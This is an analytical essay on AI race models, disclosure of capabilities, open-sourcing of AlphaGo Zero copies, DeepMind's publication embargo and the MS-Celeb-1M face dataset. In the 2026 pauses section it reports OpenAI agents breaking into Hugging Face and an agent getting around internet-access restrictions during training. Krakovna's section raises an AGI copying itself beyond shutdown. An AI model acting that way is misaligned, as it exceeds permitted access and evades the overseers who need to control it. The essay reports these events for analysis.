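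### What teams do when they know more

In the other two cases, a team has to guess how much lowering its safety slightly will improve its chances of winning. With no information, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, or ε/*n* on average. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

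With private information, a strong team knows that it will probably win and can afford to be careful. A weak team takes more risk. The formulas for *n* teams are:

| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Chance of disaster when µ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] |

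"Small" means below *en* in the first row, below en − e + 1 in the second and below *e* in the third. Above those values some teams reach complete safety and the risk falls further. The report plots the results as curves, but its formulas also give exact figures for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
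| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. A laboratory cannot return to this ignorance once it has working systems to test, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

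The abstract of "Racing to the Precipice" states that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, which is a stronger claim than the results support. In the fourth row of the table, public information lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer when µ is below about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the report, where they suggest encouraging teams to share more when both µ and enmity are low, and to keep what they know secret when either is high. They add in a note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

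Learning each other's capabilities can make teams take more risk if it reveals a close race, or less if it reveals a wide gap. Suppose µ is 4, enmity is 0.5, and two teams have capabilities of 3.50 and 3.45. If each knows only its own capability, both feel secure enough to be completely safe. If they learn that they are nearly level, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 90%. Now suppose µ is instead 1 and the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. If each team again knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.6 because it can't rule out a close rival. If it learns that its lead is 0.6, it can be completely safe.

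Adding teams usually raises the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk with public information from 42% to 67%. The exception is private information with a high µ, where only weak teams take risks and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. Even then, the risk falls only slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0% when µ is 4.

One can also apply the model to sharing research, although Armstrong and colleagues don't. Only differences in capability affect the race, so a discovery that lifted every team equally would change nothing. But if publication brings the teams closer in capability, as Bostrom expected, this is equivalent to lowering µ, which never reduces the risk, whatever the teams know. So in the model, sharing capability research has a much more predictable effect than sharing information about capabilities.

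### What the model leaves out

The race has a single prize and ends when somebody wins it. In an ordinary market, a company that comes second still has customers, so it doesn't lose everything. The model can represent this with a lower *e*, the level of enmity between teams, but this works only if every team has the same enmity towards every other and all of them know it. A laboratory that overestimated its rival's hostility would expect the rival to skimp on safety, and would take fewer precautions itself than it could have.

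The teams also agree about how dangerous each level of safety is. This assumption is optimistic because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A team that wrongly believes its shortcuts are harmless sees no risk to weigh against the benefit of winning.

The model has no government regulator to enforce rules, and a reader proposed adding one in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, listed under *ai arms race*. Suppose the law forbids any safety level below 0.5 in the earlier example with a lead of 0.05. The follower can no longer drop its precautions, so the leader can choose 0.55 without risking defeat. The chance of disaster falls from 90% to 45%, although the lead is just as small and everyone still knows it. The regulator would have to measure safety, which is harder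 than reading a benchmark score.

Safety in the model only slows a team down. The LessWrong discussion also raised the possibility that some safety work makes a system more effective in the real world, as it would if customers refused to buy an unreliable product. If each unit of safety slowed a team half as much, the follower would have to give up twice as much safety to catch up, so the leader could be twice as safe. Teams would keep doing safety work that didn't slow them down, even in the closest race.

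### Later models

In the 2013 model the team with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption in a race between two states. Each state's chance of winning depends on its score, *k*, and on a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)]

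The first *e* in each term is the mathematical constant, not enmity. When *m* is zero, each team is equally likely to win. As *m* grows, luck matters less, until the result matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Public information is safer when the race depends more on luck. If two states know that they are level and the race is decisive, a small cut in safety could turn a likely defeat into victory. If the race is mostly luck, the same cut gains very little, so neither state has much reason to make it. With private information, the states respond more slowly to a drop in decisiveness, because a weak state still fears that its rival is far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch happens when decisiveness (m)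 is 6, the level at which a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time.

Even at the extreme where the better score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for those settings, whether information is private or public. Whether making information public raises or lowers the risk depends on the assumptions, and at some settings the effect is too small to matter.

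Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races:

| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race is the most useful of these examples for judging what laboratories say about themselves. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of private information, because a boast that nobody can check doesn't reveal a capability. They argue that the Soviet Union might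 have prevented the race by credibly showing how few missiles it had. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could set off a similar race without disclosing anything true.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose four that fit, and each has other explanations. States that stayed out of the nuclear race, for example, also received civilian technology under the treaty and faced retaliation if they broke it.

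Their account of the atomic bomb is relevant to when capabilities should be disclosed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once scientists could forecast how long a bomb would take, the United States invested heavily in the project and physicists concealed their findings. A forecast is also capability information, since others can use it to judge how close the technology is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can increase risk even when it is wrong, because believing the race is decisive is enough to make states neglect safety.

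In other models, a larger lead is not always safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one, by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile states but raises it between very hostile ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also separates rivals by hostility, and finds that a laggard facing a moderately adversarial leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. News of a wide lead may therefore not be reassuring when the rivals are very hostile.

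Later work better supports the effect of extra competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that as AI systems that can help with AI research spread, more actors can work at the frontier and a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange. Both arguments concern who has the means to compete, so they count against sharing capability research but don't settle whether to share capability information.

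### Evidence from an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play two-player races online. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, but could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything depended on how often the player had chosen unsafe development, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

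Players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress, so this was a race with public information. They often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk was 90%. The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players behaved much the same when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

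The results about rivalry came from exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and the odds nearly doubled for players who were level and had just played safe. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the drop in unsafe play from being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

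This fits the idea that people who watch a rival cut corners will follow. It doesn't show that hiding the information would have made them safer, because players in every group saw their opponent's progress. Also, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model hurts everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest better transparency and monitoring as possible remedies. A player who could see that an opponent was being careful might feel less pressure to hurry.

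### Who else learns

In all these models, only competitors learn about capabilities, and they can respond to a warning only by racing. The models therefore omit any benefit from the planning by governments and the public that Bostrom hoped for.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) observes that AI research had already become much more secretive over several years, leaving outsiders with a limited or flawed picture of it. It recommends compulsory transparency, if necessary only towards government officials. In its simulated races, players commonly stole trained models or algorithmic secrets. If rivals can spy on a laboratory, secrecy may hide its work from the public but not from them.

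A laboratory can choose whom to inform about its capabilities and how much detail to give. Bostrom noted that some people would prefer to inform mainly scientific and political elites, fearing a repeat of Europe's quarrels over genetically modified crops, while others would insist that society as a whole should decide. He also suggested that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposes that developers report when a system has passed a dangerous-capability threshold, and set the thresholds high so that the reports reveal little else. A government could act on such a report, and a rival would learn from it that the threshold is reachable but not how far ahead the laboratory is.

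### Pausing in 2026

The models differ on whether stopping leaves a developer in a close race worse off. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a country that pauses while its opponent continues always becomes less secure. But this definition gives no weight to disaster, and the conclusion follows almost directly from it.

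*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for disaster and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Each of two countries can observe a moratorium, which is completely safe, or race with a safety level of 0.85. Suppose the two are equal, a country racing alone is certain to win, and disaster is worth nothing. Racing against a country that has stopped is then worth 0.85. If both stop, each has an even chance of coming first later and expects 1 − W/2, where W is the winner's advantage over the loser. Stopping is better if W is below 0.3. Equal rivals can hold back here because racing always carries a 15% risk of disaster, whereas in the 2013 model an equal rival can win by being very slightly less careful.

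Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, changed its policy in 2026 in the direction that the 2013 model would suggest. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes caution depend on the lead, much as Δ/e does in the model. But the policy states what Anthropic would do, and by August the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

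OpenAI paused training more than once while its rivals were close behind. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, and also stopped testing them and running them with tools. Earlier in September the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's best model, and Anthropic released a stronger one on 22 September.

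These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks during a close and very public race. They are weaker evidence about the final stage of a race, when a few weeks might decide who wins a prize that can't be shared. They also followed accidents that threatened OpenAI in particular, through lawsuits, lost customers or government action. A company has a selfish reason to avoid such harm even if its rivals don't slow down, but the 2013 model includes only disasters that hurt everybody equally.

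The pauses also cannot settle whether publishing capability information is harmful, because developers could see one another's benchmark results before, during and after them, which leaves no period of secrecy for comparison. Anthropic's change of policy does not settle the question either. It shows that the company cares about its lead, but not that it would have been more cautious if it had known less about its competitors.

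In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace of progress and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Such evaluators could learn what a laboratory's systems can do without telling its competitors, a role close to that of the neutral monitor Bostrom had suggested. Coordinating the pace is harder because rivals have to agree. Three days after Amodei's appeal, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

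## Papers and source code: AlphaGo Zero and its open copies

Bostrom judged openness about science and source code together, considering both favourable early on and risky near advanced AI. In her essay *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued for judging them separately. She thought publishing a paper helps research more than publishing code and is less dangerous, because outsiders struggle to turn a paper back into a working program. DeepMind unintentionally tested this a year later, in October 2017, when it described AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, in the journal *Nature* but released neither the code nor the trained model. Other programmers then set out to rebuild it.

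### Krakovna's compromise

Krakovna rejects both complete secrecy and complete openness. Secrecy could let one company build AGI and decide what values it has. Openness could let anyone with enough computing power run an AGI that nobody had finished testing, and it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down. She also thinks withholding all code would be impractical, because researchers want recognition and want others to be able to repeat their results.

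She therefore judges each item separately and sorts the items into technical information (papers, data and source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines and the make-up of ethics boards). Citing Bostrom, she writes that openness about strategic information, unlike openness about technical information, is probably good even in the long term.

This is neater than Bostrom's own view. Her strategic class includes both forecasts, which he thought could make a race more reckless, and the membership of ethics boards, which could hardly have that effect. Her lists also omit safety techniques, which he most wanted to see shared.

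She argues for releasing papers rather than code because papers leave out details that affect a neural network's performance. These include the hardware and the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the speed of learning, that researchers choose largely by trial and error. Someone who has only the paper must work these details out again.

She also proposes dividing the code itself into the objective function, which scores how well a system is doing, and the optimisation code, which changes the system to improve its score. A company could publish the objective function and keep the optimisation code secret. The public could then check whether the system's aim represents society's values, without learning how the system achieves it.

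Krakovna admits that outsiders can't easily verify how much technical information a company shares, or force it to share more or less. She suggests that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines instead. But her proposal about objectives has the same problem, since the public would have to trust that the company had used the formula it published.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games. Its neural network takes a board position, estimates who will win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search then improves on these estimates by exploring possible continuations, focusing on moves that look strong or that it has barely examined. After 1,600 steps, the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each one.

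The program played millions of games against itself in this way. Training adjusted the network to predict the results of those games and the moves the search had preferred. As the network improved, so did the search it guided, which produced better games for further training.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and was stronger than any earlier AlphaGo. In December DeepMind described AlphaZero, a simpler successor that took eight hours to reach the level AlphaGo Zero had reached in three days.

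### What the objective reveals

DeepMind published the objective as part of its description of the method, so AlphaGo Zero also shows what outsiders could learn from an objective alone. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

J = (V − z)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The network predicts a result, *v*, and the actual result is *z*, so the first part shrinks as the predictions improve. In the second part, π is the share of the search's visits that went to a move, and *p* is the probability the network gave that move. If the search spent 70% of its visits on a move to which the network gave a 20% probability, training raises that probability. The last part penalizes large network weights, θ.

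Krakovna is right to the extent that an outsider can learn something useful from this formula. It doesn't reward the program for winning by a wide margin or playing like a human, so nobody should expect the program to do either. If a company's objective rewarded something harmful, the public could object before anyone built the system.

But you can't tell from the formula what a network trained on it will be bad at. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a copy of AlphaZero trained at Facebook with the same objective. The researchers tested it on ladders, in which one player chases another's stones in a predictable sequence. Whether the chase succeeds often depends on stones far from where it starts. Human beginners learn ladders early, but the network never fully mastered them. On 100 ladder positions taken from real games, its play improved for a while, got worse when the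 researchers lowered the learning rate, and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training, even with four times as much search.

The objective stayed the same throughout, so no one could have learned from reading it when the network was good at ladders and when it was bad. Match results would not have made the weakness obvious either, since an earlier version of the program had beaten top professionals in every game. DeepMind had already reported that its own networks learned ladders late, but it had also found this by watching networks train.

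Publishing a system's objective can therefore reveal that its goal is bad, but it can't show that the system is safe. Go is also an unusually easy case, because its rules define winning exactly. Society's values have no such definition, so a developer would have to train on an approximation, and outsiders would need to test how the system behaved where the approximation was wrong.

The proposal also gives competitors more than Krakovna suggests, because a correct objective can spare them failures like one the Facebook team had. The team accidentally gave the second part of the formula 1/362 of its proper weight, and its program reached roughly the level of a good amateur and then hardly improved.

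### Rebuilding the program

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released the first version of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. In the project's description, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he called it a fairly faithful reimplementation of the published system, but it came without a trained model. With DeepMind's weights and a few TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, it would have been about as strong as the original.

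Producing the weights was much harder than writing the code. Pascutto, signing as GCP, calculated in *Zero performance*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, that repeating DeepMind's training would take him about 1,700 years. He had first estimated seven, based on the 64 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips researchers commonly use to train neural networks) listed in the paper. But the paper didn't include the amount of hardware DeepMind had used to generate the self-play games, which was probably the largest part of the computation. He hoped volunteers would share the work, but he expected between 10 and 80 of them, so it would still take 20 to 170 years.

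Volunteers did much better than that, partly because they trained smaller networks and didn't repeat all of DeepMind's training. By April 2018, Leela Zero was the strongest open-source Go program.

Facebook, which had far more hardware, trained a prototype of ELF OpenGo in April 2018, six months after DeepMind's paper. The prototype won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the humans had unlimited time. It also beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. On 2 May, Facebook released the code and the trained model for anyone to use.

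The team later trained a final version more carefully, using 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight to train the network. The full run took 16 days and produced about 20 million games, but the program was already superhuman after nine days. No professionals played this version. Tian and colleagues inferred its strength from matches against the prototype, which it beat 60% of the time by the end of training. They call it "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, but they could not test this with a match because DeepMind had not released its networks.

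Tian and colleagues also list what DeepMind's papers had left out:

| Detail | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between exploring new moves and following good ones | Not given | Not given | 1.5 |
| Temporary penalty that keeps parallel searches apart | Not given | Not given | 1.0 |
| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | Not given | 500,000 |
| Hardware for self-play | Not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |
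| Hardware for training | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 8 GPUs |

These omissions support Krakovna's point about hyperparameters. When the team set the penalty for parallel searches to 0.1 instead of 1, the program won only 22% of games against the version with the normal setting. But they found a good value by testing seven, which took little computation compared with training a network.

The information DeepMind published was more useful than what it withheld. One of its papers disclosed that AlphaZero had dropped a step in which each new network had to defeat the current one before replacing it. Facebook's researchers trained one small network by each method for 12 hours, and the one trained by AlphaZero's method won all 100 games.

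Other groups also rebuilt the method. The Chinese company Tencent released PhoenixGo with a trained network, and Minigo, another open-source project, set out to reproduce DeepMind's methods as a learning example for other programmers. In February 2019 David Wu released KataGo, which he had trained on his employer's computers. He estimated in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that it learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, measured by how often each program ran its network during self-play. KataGo won 246 games in one 400-game match.

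### What withholding the code achieved

Withholding the code gave DeepMind very little protection, because one programmer wrote a replacement in about a week. Imitators had to run some experiments to work out the missing settings. The main barrier was the computing power needed to train a model, and how much that mattered depended on who was trying to copy the program.

Pascutto could not overcome the barrier alone, and a large group of volunteers needed months to do it. Facebook had a superhuman program after half a year. It presumably spent much of that time on engineering, since the final version reached that level after only nine days of training.

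Facebook then removed the barrier for individuals by giving away its trained model, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run a superhuman Go program without training one. The volunteers behind Leela Zero also used data from Facebook's networks, which probably sped up their own training. DeepMind's decision to withhold its model had kept such a program from the public for about six and a half months, until Facebook's release. Alexander had feared that the most careless developer would set the pace for everyone, and in this case the first capable developer willing to publish decided when everyone got access.

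Withholding code did little to slow a front-runner's closest competitors in a race, since these are usually companies with enough researchers and hardware to rebuild a system from a paper. It was a better defence against people with few resources, so it was more useful for preventing misuse than for preserving a lead. Krakovna's claim that papers are safer than code is therefore sound when the worry is a lone programmer, but much weaker when it is a rival laboratory.

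The case also shows that releasing a trained model can give others much more than releasing source code. Facebook's engineers kept changing their code while they trained the prototype, so even they could not reproduce it, but people who downloaded the model could run it.

AlphaGo Zero was probably easier to copy than most systems. A Go program can generate its own training data by playing, whereas a company copying a system that learns from human writing or private records would first have to obtain the data. The makers of a Go program can also see at once whether it is improving. Facebook had an earlier Go program to build on. DeepMind also made no attempt to hide how AlphaGo Zero worked, and potential imitators knew from its paper that a program could learn Go without human games.

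### A model of drift towards openness

If one developer can undo another's restraint by publishing, the field may drift towards openness even if some laboratories resist. Reddel (2020) tried to model this drift in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University.

Reddel treats openness as a space with 11 dimensions. He files science, source code, data, safety techniques and development tools under Krakovna's technical class. The strategic class contains capabilities, goals, forecasts, the composition of ethics boards, and the timing and audience of a release. Trained models count as source code, although he notes that researchers can publish the two separately. Each dimension has five levels from very low to very high, which gives about 49 million combinations. (Reddel gives 161,051, having calculated 11⁵ instead of 5¹¹, but his argument doesn't depend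 on the number.)

In the model, the field moves to a new combination each year, usually a nearby one because habits change slowly. Recent years influence each move more than earlier ones. Reddel adds a bias towards openness and compares the result to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Whenever a red ball is drawn, it goes back with extra red balls, and the number of extras grows over time. A blue ball goes back with one extra ball of each colour. Blue may come up often at first, but eventually nearly every ball is red. Likewise, he argues, AI development will eventually settle in the most open corner of the space.

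Reddel gives three reasons for the bias toward openness. Scientists and programmers have a long tradition of sharing their work. Laboratories that stop sharing face criticism, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. And once something is on the internet, nobody can reliably remove it. Reddel fears that if AGI came to seem close, researchers who had grown up with extreme openness would not accept secrecy in time. He recommends being as open as possible about safety techniques, goals and ethics boards, while making science, code, data and tools less open, or at least no more open than they already are.

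The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory that can't withdraw an old paper can still decide not to publish the next one. For example, *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists PhoenixGo's trained network as available, and KataGo received an update in August 2026, but DeepMind doesn't have to publish anything new as a result.

Reddel mentions competition as a reason why some companies don't reveal what their algorithms can do, but he doesn't include it among his reasons for the bias or give it a separate role in the model. He also acknowledges that the bias might be tiny or affect only some dimensions, and that the field might take so long to reach the open corner that the prediction wouldn't matter.

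### DeepMind's limits on publication

Five years later, in April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made its research papers harder to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which relays the same report, management blocked some papers altogether.

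One current researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper now. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI based its GPT models on the neural network design it described. This is a more consequential example than AlphaGo Zero of a paper helping a well-funded rival. Slashdot's extract also mentions investors' concern that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

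Embargoing a paper may protect a lead better than withholding its code, because competitors get the ideas later. If DeepMind had held back its AlphaGo Zero paper for six months, Facebook might not have produced its copy until late 2018, assuming nobody leaked the method or discovered it independently. But the strategists had wanted secrecy for safety, while DeepMind's scientists described a commercial motive. A company that gains a longer lead this way may use the extra time to develop products instead of running safety tests.

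Commercial interests also seem to have influenced what DeepMind withheld. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the researchers' claim that DeepMind held back papers showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Outsiders could use such papers to judge existing systems, though the papers might do little to help anyone build a better one.

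These accounts all come from one newspaper report, and DeepMind disputes the impression it gives. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, the company says that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process spares researchers from spending time on work it won't approve. But DeepMind could publish that many papers and still delay the most important ones.

Reddel expected criticism from other researchers to make moves towards secrecy difficult. DeepMind made its changes even though they caused friction among its staff. One laboratory's behaviour over five years can't refute a model that allows temporary moves towards secrecy, but a better model would include the commercial incentive to keep research secret, which might outweigh the scientific tradition of sharing it.

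DeepMind has also been slow to release information that is much less useful for copying a system. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document describing how a company built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

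Anyone could see that the card was missing, and British lawmakers complained about it. The embargo on papers was much harder to detect, and the public learned of it because scientists talked to a newspaper. Krakovna had warned that outsiders would struggle to check how much technical information a company shares. The joint guidelines she proposed for publishing research would have the same problem unless the companies agreed to let someone see what they withheld.

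## Data: the MS-Celeb-1M face collection

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, most machine learning systems can't generate their own training data, so a developer that shares data gives outsiders something they couldn't get from a paper or a program. But data seems to have received less attention than anything else on Bostrom's list. Krakovna grouped it with papers and code as technical information, and Bostrom discussed it mostly in two endnotes.

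In one note Bostrom writes that sharing data is much like sharing science and code, except that developers sometimes have to protect users' privacy. He adds that many data sets suit only one application and do little for general research, for which another set might serve just as well. In the other note, on monopoly, he thinks it unlikely that a small group could control most of the world's computing power, but he finds the same question about data harder to answer because it depends on which data matters most at the time.

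The main text of his paper gives data a larger role, because developers who shared their algorithms would still differ in data and computing power. Sharing data should therefore shrink the front-runner's lead too. He probably said so little about sharing data because he was concerned with superintelligence, which a collection of faces or road scenes would not help anyone build.

### Lawrence's objection

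Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, thought data mattered more than code. He had chaired the conference that OpenAI's founders chose for their announcement, and he responded three days later in The Guardian with *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015). He compared a learning algorithm to a recipe, for which someone still has to supply the eggs and flour (data) and the oven (computing power).

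Lawrence wrote that the ideas behind the recent progress had all come from universities, and that a shortage of data and large computers had held the field back. He suspected that Facebook and Google published their methods so freely because the companies' real value lay in what they knew about their users. He thought that if OpenAI wanted everyone to benefit from AI, it would have to help everyone get good data, and he expected that to be harder than sharing algorithms.

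Two months later, Sutskever told Musk that the missing ingredient was ideas. AlphaGo Zero suggests that the missing ingredient varies by task, since Lawrence's objection doesn't apply to a game like Go. Lawrence was also promoting his own cause, as he had founded the Open Data Science Initiative the year before. He noted that the companies' data was about "each one of us", but did not ask whether those people would want it shared.

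### What Microsoft released

In 2016 Microsoft did for face recognition roughly what Lawrence had asked for. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *MS-Celeb-1M*, complained that companies trained their systems on private collections much larger than anything available to universities. They released a collection of their own to narrow the gap, and compared it with the others:

| Collection | People | Images | Available to outsiders |
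|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, previously the largest public set | 10,000 | 500,000 | Yes |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | About 10 million | Yes |
| Facebook's | 4,000 | 4.4 million | No |
| Google's | 8 million | 100–200 million | No |

The Microsoft team started with Freebase, a public database of facts about people and things. They ranked the real people in it by how often their names appeared on the web and kept the top million. They took about 100 pictures of each of the first 100,000 from popular search engines. They didn't check these pictures by hand, because there were too many and neural networks can tolerate some errors. They published only names and database identifiers for the other 900,000, and encouraged researchers to find more pictures themselves.

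The MS-Celeb-1M paper calls all one million people on its list celebrities, but more than 90% of them appeared in fewer than 30 documents on the web. About a quarter of the people in its test came from this obscure group, because the aim was a system that could recognise them too.

Guo and colleagues also trained a network on the collection to show what it could do. They let the network decline to answer when it was unsure, and required 95% of its answers to be right. At that level of accuracy, it answered for 73% of a random set of test pictures and 44% of a harder set chosen to look unlike the training pictures.

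### The people in the pictures

Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, investigated who was in the collection and who was using it. In *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey 2021), he counted 69,219 images of 798 journalists. He also found 220 pictures of the artist Ai Weiwei and 101 of the women's rights activist Manal al-Sharif. Microsoft had not asked for anyone's consent, and people whom the *Financial Times* contacted did not know they were included. One of them, the technology writer Adam Greenfield, told the newspaper he was "in no sense a public person".

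The newspaper's June 2019 report, published in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, also names Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *Surveillance Capitalism*, and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill. Harvey's table indicates that Microsoft published their names but no pictures. The names alone were still enough to expose people on the list, because researchers at a laboratory run jointly by the Chinese company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used them as search terms and gathered about seven million images of another 285,000 people.

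According to The Irish Times, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii all used the collection. SenseTime and Megvii supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities were tracking and interning Uighurs and other Muslims. Researchers from a Chinese military university also used the images in work with colleagues at Microsoft's Asian laboratory.

The evidence for this comes from research papers, which show that these organisations had the images, but not that they used them to train the products sold in Xinjiang, or that those products would have been worse without them. Harvey sometimes goes further than his evidence. He mentions a Chinese system for tracking foreign journalists because Huawei helped build it and had also used MS-Celeb-1M, but he doesn't show that the system was trained on these images.

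A release like this can harm the people in the pictures, who lose control over their images, and others who may suffer when somebody uses the resulting system to identify them. The second group is potentially much larger, because a face recognition network usually learns to compare any two faces, including faces that were not in its training data. Even if Microsoft had obtained consent from all 100,000 people in the collection, that would not have protected a Uighur whom the police identified with a camera.

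Neither harm depends on a race to build advanced AI. Bostrom remarked that many data sets suit only one application, which is a reason to worry less about racing but also makes misuse easier to foresee. He had listed face recognition among the technologies that governments could use against dissidents. Developers can make an exception to openness for a collection of labelled faces much more easily than for a general learning algorithm.

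### Withdrawal

Microsoft took the collection offline in April 2019, days after the *Financial Times* first reported on it. The company said that the employee who ran the site had since left, and that "the research challenge is over". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought Microsoft's lawyers had probably worried about European data protection law, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. Microsoft said it knew of no such problem.

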